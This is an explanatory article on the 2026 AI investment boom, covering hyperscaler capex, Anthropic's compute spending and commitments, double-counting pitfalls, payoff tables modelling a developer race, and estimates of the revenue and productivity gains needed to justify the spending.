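# Why companies and governments are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and what this means for the AI race

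## What is the money buying, and what makes it a race?

The AI investment boom is the surge of spending on chips, data centers and electricity that followed OpenAI's launch of the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Four American companies account for much of it: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta (Facebook's parent). Together they expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, according to company guidance added up on October 30 in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Accountants call this capital expenditure, or capex, to distinguish it from running costs such as wages and power bills.

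Most of the money goes to compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build today's most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. Hyperscalers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, own very large data centers and rent out computing power. Analysts usually count Meta as a hyperscaler too, though it builds mainly for its own use. Google is both a developer and a hyperscaler, and other companies in the industry also have two roles.

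### Where a dollar goes

The best view of how money moves between these companies comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the maker of the Claude models filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, or about 55 cents for every dollar of revenue.

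Most of those 55 cents go to companies that own data centers, among them Amazon, Google and Microsoft. As of 2026, OpenAI likewise rented its compute chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Data center owners then pay construction firms, power suppliers and chip makers such as Nvidia. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, put the four big companies' capital spending at $207 billion for the third quarter of 2026, most of it for chips and data centers.

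Investors' money, like customers' money, goes to the AI developer, which uses it to pay for compute. Sometimes the investor also supplies that compute. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, and, along with Microsoft, they also sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Money that Amazon invests in Anthropic can therefore return to Amazon as payment for computing power, an arrangement that people in finance call circular.

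Adding up what every business receives overstates the size of the AI boom. In an invented example, customers pay a developer $100, the developer pays a hyperscaler $55, the hyperscaler pays a chip maker $40, and the chip maker pays its factory $15. The receipts total $210, but customers put in only $100. The other $110 is the same money counted again as it passes from one business to the next. Economists avoid this by counting only what each business keeps after paying the next one, here $45, $15, $25 and $15, which adds up to $100.

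Real accounts are harder to untangle because the payments fall in different years. A hyperscaler buys its chips up front and earns the money back in rent over several years, so the same chips can appear as capex in 2026 and as part of a developer's compute bill in 2027 and 2028. Epoch AI cautions that its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending covers cloud fees, not the capital cost of the data centers. Both parties to a contract also report it in their own accounts. SpaceX, which owns xAI, disclosed in its prospectus a May 2026 agreement under which Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic reports its dealings with SpaceX as a cost. Adding together SpaceX's capex, its expected rent and Anthropic's commitments counts the same chips three times.

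Even revenue depends on which sales a company counts. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was approaching $50 billion, after a figure of about $70 billion had circulated for weeks. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), recounting the report, explains that investors had scaled up OpenAI's figure to make it comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts what customers buy through cloud partners and OpenAI does not.

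### One pool of chips, three uses

Developers use compute mainly for training, inference and research experiments. Training adjusts a model on large amounts of data, and afterwards on practice tasks, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model for a user, which happens every time somebody asks a chatbot a question. Research experiments test which ideas work before a developer uses them in a large training run.

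These uses compete because an hour on a chip can go to only one of them. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and told investors that customers want more than it can supply. During such a shortage, chips used to serve customers are unavailable to the research staff. The company can buy extra capacity at short notice, but usually at a higher price per unit.

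Research gets the larger share. Of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access to Claude took at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. OpenAI's split in 2024 was similar, with about $5 billion for research and development and $1.8 billion for inference, according to Epoch AI's reconstruction. The OpenAI figures are rough because they rely on press reports of documents shown to investors and on projections for the last quarter of the year.

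Surprisingly little of the research money goes into final training runs, the ones that produce the models companies release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. They estimated what each company's released models cost to train and divided that by its research compute spending over a matching period. Final runs accounted for 9.6% at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure is shaky because about 40% of its training cost is an estimate for a single video model, and without that model family the share drops to roughly 12%. It still seems fairly certain that all three companies spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs.

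It matters for the race because companies behind the frontier can use what the leaders learn from their experiments. They can read the leaders' papers, listen to rumors or train on the output of the leaders' models, and so skip much of the trial and error that the leaders paid for. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in their ratios and found the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax fits the pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

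Frontier developers also don't get all the new compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Total capital spending on AI is therefore much larger than the budget of a race between a handful of labs.

### Spent, raised, promised, planned

Headlines use the word "investment" for very different sums. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) warns that venture capital, corporate capital spending and public research funding are separate statistical categories, and that comparing them can make AI look more exceptional than it is.

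Capex is the most certain of these figures, because the company has already paid for the assets or expects to within the year. But forecasts can still change, as when Microsoft cut its 2026 figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

Venture funding is money investors give a young company in return for a stake, and the company need not spend it soon. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, on Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). When it spends that money on compute, the same dollars will be counted again under another heading.

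The most startling numbers come from purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy over several years. In the autumn of 2026, a reader could have seen all of the following totals for Anthropic alone.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 29 | at least $518 billion | Expected spending over a decade, which Reuters took from an earlier confidential prospectus |
| October 26 | up to $807 billion | MarketWatch's sum of possible spending, mixing firm and optional deals |
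| November 2 | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of contractual obligations, leaving out $150 to 175 billion of possible payments |
| November 10 | $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations, some running to 2045 |

The September and October totals come via IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, which cautions that they are not interchangeable. The November totals come from National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion (about 8%) falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. That is still several times what Anthropic was spending in the first half of the year.

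Some commitments are also easier to leave than others. By October, Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX had grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, payments over the notice period would total roughly $9 billion. Anthropic's deals with Google and Amazon are much stricter, because it owes minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity.

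The hyperscalers have also committed to future spending. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* added up the commitments in the latest filings of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle as of autumn 2026 and got more than $3 trillion, about $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Some of the leases run for up to 30 years, and part of the total is unrelated to data centers.

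An announced plan is weaker than a commitment because a company can announce one without signing anything. SpaceX's plan to spend $278 billion on data centers in 2027, compared with $88.1 billion of investment in 2026, counts as an announced plan until the company signs contracts for it. A public appropriation is money that a legislature has authorized a government to spend, often over several years. Tax relief for data centers is never counted as an appropriation because the state forgoes that money instead of paying it out.

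### When is it a race?

In the strict sense that matters for safety, an AI race is a situation in which each developer or state moves faster than it otherwise would because a rival might get there first. The test is whether a developer would slow down if its rival vanished and everything else stayed the same. Newspapers use the word more loosely. Al Bayan writes of the biggest companies in "the data center race", and Finance.ua describes SpaceX as joining an "investment race".

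Plenty of hurried, expensive building fails this test. If a town gets a railway station, three hotels may go up on the same street within a year, simply because travelers have started to arrive. Each owner might have built just as quickly alone. A good part of AI spending could be like that. Anthropic has more customers than it can serve, and a company in that position would order chips even if it had no competitors. A rival can even slow a company down, by taking customers who would have paid for the next data center. (Whether rivals push each other into spending more than the prize is worth is a separate question, which economists study under the name of contest theory.)

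Other evidence suggests that AI companies are racing. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI could have put more time and compute into GPT-5, its main model of 2025, and probably chose not to because of strong market pressure. If so, OpenAI is racing in the strict sense, but Epoch AI is inferring its motives from outside. Leads are also short. Epoch AI found that abilities that appear at the frontier are likely to be widely available in less than a year, so a developer that stops improving its models soon has nothing special to sell. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. This statement comes from a prospectus, where companies list even remote risks, so it may overstate the danger. But if Anthropic believes it, the company has a reason to hurry that a monopolist would lack.

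A company may order chips partly to serve customers and partly out of fear of a rival, and nobody outside the company can tell from the order how much each reason mattered. Racing is a matter of degree, and the degree is how many months sooner something happens because of the rival.

### Two games

A race can be harmless, and buyers often gain from one. The worry about AI is that developers might move faster by taking less care, for instance by cutting short the tests they run before a release. Game theorists have two standard models of this choice. In both, developers A and B each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to be careful or fast. The numbers are invented and show only how good each outcome is, with A's payoff first and B's second.

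The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for being fast. A does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Economists call this outcome an equilibrium because neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice.

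The stag hunt goes back to Rousseau. His hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may be tempted to leave to chase a hare.

| Stag hunt | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A is fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is fast, A still does best by being fast, for a payoff of 2 rather than 1. But if B is careful, A now does best by being careful too, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3. So there are two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both are fast, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

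Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. In the stag hunt, being careful gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and being fast gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so being careful is better for A only if A thinks B is more likely than not to be careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, the averages are 1 + 2*p* for careful and 2 + 2*p* for fast, so fast is better by exactly 1 whatever A believes about B. More trust therefore can't make careful the better choice. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty of more than 1 on going fast, which would make careful better whatever B does.

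The two tables differ only in the order of the two best outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer would rather speed ahead of a careful rival than have both be careful, while in the stag hunt it would rather both be careful. A developer who thinks a serious accident would ruin everyone, including the winner, has payoffs closer to the stag hunt. Researchers have worked this out in detail with formal models of racing and safety.

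It is hard to tell from what companies say whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone, because Anthropic sees no use in it unless the whole industry does the same. A company in a stag hunt would say this if it distrusted its rivals, but so would a company in a prisoner's dilemma, which would gladly sign a binding deal that raised its payoff from 2 to 3. The two games would lead to different behavior only if Anthropic knew that its rivals were being careful and that nobody could punish it for speeding up. It would then stay careful in a stag hunt but speed up in a prisoner's dilemma.

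## How much are companies spending?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect their combined capital spending to reach $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, nearly triple the roughly $250 billion they spent in 2024. Tom's Hardware put the 2025 total at $410 billion. The 2024 figure follows from Fitzgerald's calculation that spending in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to 84% of the 2024 total.

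The 2026 range is guidance, the amount companies tell investors they expect to spend. It changed a lot during the year. The table shows this range next to what each company spent from July to September, in billions of dollars.

| Company | Spent, third quarter 2025 | Spent, third quarter 2026 | Guidance for 2026, as of January | Guidance for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 34.2 | 75.8 | 200 | 220 |
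| Alphabet | 24.0 | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 34.9 | 45.2 | over 140 | 170 |
| Meta | 19.4 | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| All four | about 113 | about 207 | over 640 | 720–740 |

Fitzgerald compiled the guidance and estimated the January figure for Microsoft. Amazon's spending figure comes from Finance.ua, which cites the Financial Times, and its figure for the year before comes from CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025). Microsoft's spending figure comes from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Meta's earnings release (2026) confirms its $34.9 billion figure and its guidance. The 2025 figures for Alphabet and Meta are calculated from the growth rates Fitzgerald gives.

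Amazon's annual capital spending also rose, from $77.6 billion in 2024 to $128.3 billion in 2025. These totals are calculated from Amazon's *AMZN Q4 2025 Earnings Release*, which reports that the company's operations brought in $139.5 billion of cash in 2025, that $11.2 billion was left after capital spending, and that this spending was $50.7 billion higher than the year before.

### Why the totals disagree

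Fitzgerald's own total for the third quarter is just over $210 billion, about $3 billion more than the table shows. The difference comes from Amazon's finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases on credit. Companies have several ways of counting these leases.

Suppose a company leases $10 billion of servers for five years. Microsoft's headline capex figure would include all $10 billion when the lease begins. Meta's would include roughly $2 billion a year, because Meta counts the principal as it repays it. A count of cash purchases alone would exclude the lease.

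The choice of capex measure can affect growth rates even more than totals. Microsoft's headline capex rose about 30% in a year, from $34.9 billion to $45.2 billion. But its cash capex more than doubled to $39.4 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). A year earlier, the gap between the two measures was at least $15 billion, most of it leases. By the third quarter of 2026, it had shrunk to about $6 billion because Microsoft was buying more of its equipment outright. Its cash spending therefore grew much faster than the amount of equipment it took on.

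Over nine months the gap between the measures is wider. Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion for the four companies from January to September, while cash purchases come to about $497 billion. Microsoft accounts for most of the difference, with $118 billion on its headline measure and about $106 billion in cash. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so the quarter that ended in September 2026 belongs to its fiscal 2027. A table that mixes fiscal and calendar years can be off by six months, which matters during a spending boom.

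These differences are too small to matter much, since the widest is under 4%. A bigger uncertainty is whether the guidance for 2026 will hold, especially Amazon's. Amazon (2026) reported cash flows for the twelve months to September that imply capital spending of about $211 billion. It spent about $38 billion of that in the last quarter of 2025, leaving roughly $172 billion for the first nine months of 2026. To end the year at $220 billion, Amazon would have to spend only about $48 billion in the fourth quarter, after $75.8 billion in the third. Some large payments may have happened to fall in the third quarter. But if Amazon keeps up its third-quarter pace, it will finish the year near $250 billion, and the four companies together will exceed the top of their range.

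### What the money buys, and how much of it is for AI

Most of the spending goes to computers. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which it expects to use for seven to 40 years. At Microsoft, about three quarters of capital spending went to short-lived assets, mainly processors (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). Microsoft also opened 24 data centers on five continents during the quarter (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*).

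These proportions fit a rule of thumb that economists use when they have no company accounts. *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), assumes that the building makes up a quarter of a new data center's cost and the equipment three quarters. A company that wants to stay in AI therefore has to replace most of its data center within about six years, whereas a railway company could use the same track for decades, so the common comparison between the two is a little off.

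Some of the increase also reflects higher prices. Amazon raised its spending guidance from $200 billion to $220 billion during the year, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the main reason was the cost of memory chips (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). Much of that extra $20 billion therefore buys no extra computing. Microsoft's finance chief also mentioned higher memory and storage costs.

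It's harder to say how much of the capex is for AI, because the companies don't report it separately. Amazon describes its spending as mostly for AI, but the $220 billion also covers robots and satellites. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $51.1 billion in the third quarter, about 65% of the company's total with leases included. The division also hosts websites and databases that would exist without AI, so its capex is only a rough measure of AI spending. Alphabet says the "vast majority" of its capex went to technical infrastructure that supports its AI investments, but the same servers may also handle ordinary searches.

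The growth in spending since 2024 allows a rough estimate of AI's share. Suppose that none of the $250 billion the four companies spent in 2024 was for AI, and that they spend the same amount on non-AI projects in 2026. AI would then account for the remaining $470 billion to $490 billion, or about two thirds of the total. The true share is probably higher, because much of the 2024 money already went to AI. It would be lower only if spending on warehouses, satellites and ordinary cloud services had grown a lot since then, and Amazon, at least, attributes most of its recent spending growth to AI.

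### Spending outside the four companies' capex

Capex also leaves out what partners pay to build data centers for a company. Meta owns 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and it will rent the finished buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Its partners pay for the other 80%, so about $33 billion doesn't appear in Meta's capex.

Contracts for later years are even larger. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. These contracts cover computing capacity, inventory and energy over many years. They total more than five times what Alphabet plans to spend in 2026, and about a third of the $3 trillion that Al Bayan counted for five companies. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of obligations can't simply be added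 to that total, because Anthropic owes part of the money to Google and Amazon.

Unlike the other large builders, Oracle, which rents computing power to OpenAI, expects its capital spending to peak in its current financial year and the next one, according to CNA. SpaceX, by contrast, has announced $278 billion in spending for 2027 on its Colossus data centers in Tennessee. That is more than Amazon, the biggest spender, expects to spend this year.

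Chinese companies have announced much smaller sums. In February 2025 Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business, said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, a twelfth of Amazon's guidance for 2026. Amazon spent more than Alibaba's three-year total in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Alibaba, because its plan predates Amazon's figures and it said within months that it would exceed the plan.

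### Compared with earlier booms

Dollar totals from different decades are hard to compare, so economists usually divide investment by the size of the economy. To do this for the United States, Aldasoro and colleagues took official figures for data center construction, multiplied them by three to estimate the equipment inside, and added the construction of factories for chips and other electronics. The result was about 1% of GDP by mid-2025. They then compared it with how far investment rose in earlier booms.

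| Boom | What the comparison counts | Size relative to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| American AI boom, to mid-2025 | Data centers with their equipment, and electronics factories | about 1% |
| American shale oil and gas, 2003–2014 | Exploration, shafts and wells | similar |
| American dot-com boom, 1994–2000 | Computers, other information equipment and software | about twice as large |
| Japanese commercial property, 1984–1991 | Private investment other than housing | over five times as large |
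| Australian mining, 2005–2012 | Private investment in mining | over five times as large |

The AI boom looks modest on this measure, but the same bulletin reports that total American investment in information technology, including ordinary office computers and software, had reached 5% of GDP and passed its dot-com peak. Companies were already spending heavily on computers before the AI boom, so the total can set a record even though the increase from AI is only half as big as the dot-com increase.

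The companies that produce information technology are funding the current boom, whereas in the 1990s almost all the money came from businesses that used it, such as banks replacing their computers. A handful of boards can therefore speed up or slow down much of the spending, which was never true in the dot-com years.

The 1% figure is also out of date. Data centers made up about half of it, and the four companies' quarterly capex has grown by 84% since the third quarter of 2025. If American data center investment has grown at the same rate and factory building has stayed flat, the total is now around 1.4% of GDP. That is closer to the dot-com boom but still well below it, and far below Japan or Australia.

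Dividing the four companies' guidance by American GDP, which is a little over $30 trillion, gives a higher figure of between 2% and 2.5%, about the size of the dot-com increase. But the guidance includes spending outside the United States, as well as Amazon's warehouses and satellites, so the boom looks larger than it would under the method Aldasoro and colleagues used for the earlier ones.

### What companies and analysts expect for 2027

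None of the four had given a figure for 2027 by the end of October, but they had said which way their spending would go. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion between them unless the industry deliberately slows down. Morgan Stanley forecast in September that cloud companies worldwide would spend $1.2 trillion, according to a headline in Yicai, a Chinese newspaper. Morgan Stanley's forecast covers more companies, so the two are closer than they look.

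Spending $1 trillion would mean slower growth. The four companies' capex rose by about 64% in 2025 and is on course to rise by nearly 80% in 2026, to $730 billion. An increase from there to $1 trillion would be 37%, or about $270 billion, compared with about $320 billion in 2026.

Past forecasts are a reason to treat both numbers with caution. In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues cited analysts who expected yearly spending on American data centers to grow by $100 billion to $225 billion over five years. The four companies' worldwide capex, a broader measure, is growing by more than that in a single year. Spending can also fall short of a forecast, as Microsoft's did because of late deliveries.

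## What returns do companies expect?

Some of this spending would make sense even if each company had no competitors. Customers already pay a great deal for AI computing, and the companies hope AI will eventually do a good part of the work people are now paid for.

### What customers already pay

The three largest cloud businesses had combined revenue of about $110 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 56% from a year earlier. The table shows their revenue in billions of dollars.

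| Cloud business | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 33.0 | 46.0 | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | about 22.4 | 33.2 | 48% |
| Google Cloud | 15.2 | 30.7 | 103% |

The dollar figures come from IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026), except Azure's for 2025, which is calculated from its growth rate. All three businesses also sell ordinary computing, so only part of their revenue comes from AI.

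Google Cloud's growth has sped up the most, from 63% in the first quarter (Alphabet, *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026) to 82% in the second (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). But some of the latest jump comes from selling hardware. Google now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, and these sales contributed meaningfully to growth (Haranas, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, 2026). Customers who rent computing pay every month, but a customer who buys a system may not buy another for years. On the other hand, Google doesn't have to build data centers for systems installed in someone else's.

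Sales may even understate demand. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeds supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said his company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and that customers take up the capacity almost as fast. These executives have good reason to describe demand as strong, since they are asking investors for patience, but profits also suggest that it is. Amazon reported that AWS earned $17.8 billion in the quarter, up from $11.4 billion a year earlier. Google Cloud's operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*).

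These profits already account for depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its life. But a company starts charging depreciation only when equipment goes into use. Chips bought for unfinished data centers don't reduce profits yet, so margins look better during a building boom than they will later.

Cloud companies also have large backlogs of services that customers have signed up to buy but not yet received. Alphabet's cloud backlog passed $460 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly double the figure three months earlier and equal to almost six years of sales at that quarter's pace. But a backlog turns into revenue only if the customers can pay, and some of the biggest customers are AI developers such as Anthropic, which will have to grow enormously to pay what they have promised.

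It's hard to tell how fast the developers are growing, because many of the run rates, or annualized revenues, in the news come from unnamed sources. Anthropic's prospectus reports revenue for the first half of 2026 that works out to about $33 billion a year. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that the run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. These figures can both be right if sales rose sharply in the spring, but only the prospectus figure is a company statement. The two competing figures for OpenAI both come from press reports, and Axios took the higher one from unnamed sources.

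AI can also hurt a company's older business. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, and some investors fear that people are asking chatbots instead of searching. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that its cloud revenue had doubled, but its shares fell almost 13% the next day.

### How much revenue would pay for the assets

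Suppose companies buy $700 billion of AI assets, roughly what the four biggest spenders will lay out in 2026. They need to earn that money back before the assets wear out or become obsolete, along with a return that makes the risk worthwhile. The sum works like a mortgage, with equal payments each year that cover both the loan and the interest:

yearly cash needed = 700 × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

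Here *r* is the required return and *n* is the life of the assets in years. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts with a return of 15% and a life of four years for servers and AI chips. With these values, the formula gives $245 billion a year.

Revenue has to be higher than $245 billion, because the companies also pay for power, staff and repairs. Assuming that 60 cents of each dollar remain after these running costs, the companies need about $409 billion of revenue to generate that much cash. Using Google Cloud's 36% operating margin instead would count the cost of the chips twice, because that margin is already calculated after depreciation.

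| Life of the assets | Yearly revenue needed at a 15% return | Yearly revenue needed at a 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $511 billion | $469 billion |
| 4 years | $409 billion | $368 billion |
| 6 years | $308 billion | $268 billion |

The revenue needed each year depends more on how long the assets last than on the return companies expect. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, and if they become obsolete after four, they need to bring in a third more revenue each year. Buildings last much longer, so if 35% of the money goes into data centers that last 20 years, roughly Alphabet's split, the revenue needed in the four-year case falls from $409 billion to about $331 billion. With a margin of 40 cents on the dollar instead of 60, the table's four-year figure rises from $409 billion to $613 billion.

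This revenue would have to come on top of what older equipment earns. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the three cloud businesses added $39 billion of quarterly revenue, or $157 billion a year. That is well short of even the six-year figure, but the comparison leaves out some returns. Many of the chips bought in 2026 won't earn anything until 2027, and companies use others for their own products, such as Meta's advertising, whose revenue isn't counted as cloud revenue.

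The required revenue also grows with each year of spending. Spending $700 billion a year for four years would require about $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue from those assets if the equipment lasts six years, and $1.6 trillion if it lasts four. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to become a trillion-dollar business within five to ten years. Reaching a trillion dollars from the current run rate of $184 billion would take growth of 40% a year for five years or 18% a year for ten.

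### The value of paid work

Sales of that size are hard to imagine if AI remains a better kind of office software. Employers spend much more on wages than on software, so sales that large are more plausible if AI does some of the work they now pay people to do.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI does a tenth of the work of 100 million people who each produce $175,000 a year. That work is worth $1.75 trillion a year. The companies selling AI can't charge the full amount, because customers need a reason to switch and competitors can undercut the price. If the sellers keep a fifth, they collect $350 billion a year, which lies between the four-year and six-year cases at a 15% return. So the $700 billion could pay off without AI replacing most workers, if AI does a modest part of many jobs and sellers keep a reasonable share of the gain.

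Some executives hope for far more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" around 2028, with millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Wachter and Wachter estimate its output by treating it as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. The total is about $52 trillion a year, more than one and a half times the GDP of the United States. This is their calculation, not Amodei's, and it assumes that the economy could find well-paid uses for all that extra labor.

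SpaceX told investors that its possible market in AI is worth $26.5 trillion a year. According to Wachter and Wachter, $22.7 trillion of that is an outside estimate of the entire digital economy in 2026, which SpaceX lists under "enterprise applications". The $26.5 trillion figure is therefore close to useless as an estimate of what AI companies will sell.

AI that speeds up scientific research could be worth even more to society, and AI that improves AI would help a developer stay ahead. But inventors usually keep only a small part of the value their inventions create, so a large benefit to society may not bring a large return to whoever paid for the chips.

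### What the spending implies about beliefs

Capital spending commits a company's money in a way that its executives' predictions don't. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan, of the investment firm Point72, therefore tried to infer what companies believe from what they spend, an approach economists call revealed preference. In a working paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated in June 2026 without peer review, they examine how much more productive AI would have to become for the spending to break even.

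Wachter and Wachter first estimate how much equipment the companies owned before the boom. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capex in 2022. They assume that a quarter of the equipment stops being useful each year and that spending in 2022 only replaced this loss. The five companies would then have owned $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of equipment.

A company that wants to maximize its profit keeps buying equipment until the last dollar spent earns just enough to cover depreciation and the required return. If AI becomes more productive, more purchases earn enough. In the model, the amount of equipment companies want rises in proportion to productivity, so if productivity grows by a factor of *m*, they want to own 620*m*.

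Their spending from 2024 to 2027 then has to cover one year's depreciation on the old equipment, the increase from 620 to 620*m*, and three years' depreciation on the larger stock:

620 × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25*m*) = 620 × (1.75*m* − 0.75)

The five companies' capex for those four years totals $2,452 billion, which gives *m* ≈ 2.7. The required return drops out of the calculation, so using 20% instead of 15% doesn't change the answer.

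The value of *m* also depends on the other inputs. Wachter and Wachter had to estimate spending for 2027 themselves, and their $1,090 billion makes up 44% of the total. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, *m* would be about 2.4. The timing of the spending matters more. The formula puts all of the catching up in the first year, although actual spending rose toward the end. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter calculated that moving it to the end would raise *m* to between 3.4 and 5.0. Accounting for higher prices would lower *m*, because the model treats every dollar as buying equipment, while much of Amazon's latest increase went on more expensive memory chips.

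In this model, the AI sector produced about 3.1% of American GDP before the boom. Multiplying that by 2.7 gives 8.4%, so the economy ends up about 5% larger by 2030 than it would have been otherwise. Jessica Wachter compared the yearly effect to the information technology boom of the 1990s in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026).

The paper's much larger figures depend on further booms of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of one in 2029 and the same chance in 2030.

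| Further booms | Probability | Extra cumulative GDP growth by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5 percentage points | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20 percentage points | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58 percentage points | 39% |

They chose 50% because uncertainty is greatest at even odds. Only the 5 points follow from the spending, so Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, treats that case as the most useful and the other two as tail scenarios. Even the 5 points could be too low, because the model leaves out any benefit that other industries get from cheaper AI.

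Still, the calculation can't show that the companies are right. It would also have shown a productivity boom from fiber-optic cables in the late 1990s, shortly before the telecom crash. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the 2.7 figure is what managers believe, and that the true gain is smaller if managers are caught up in a bubble, have misjudged the technology or are overbuilding because of their rivals.

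Repeating the calculation for each company as if it were the only one to survive partly addresses the question of rivalry. The required factor is then 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. So each company seems to expect a large gain even when considered alone. But this doesn't remove the effect of rivalry from the data, because a company that spends extra for fear of being overtaken will look like one that expects high returns.

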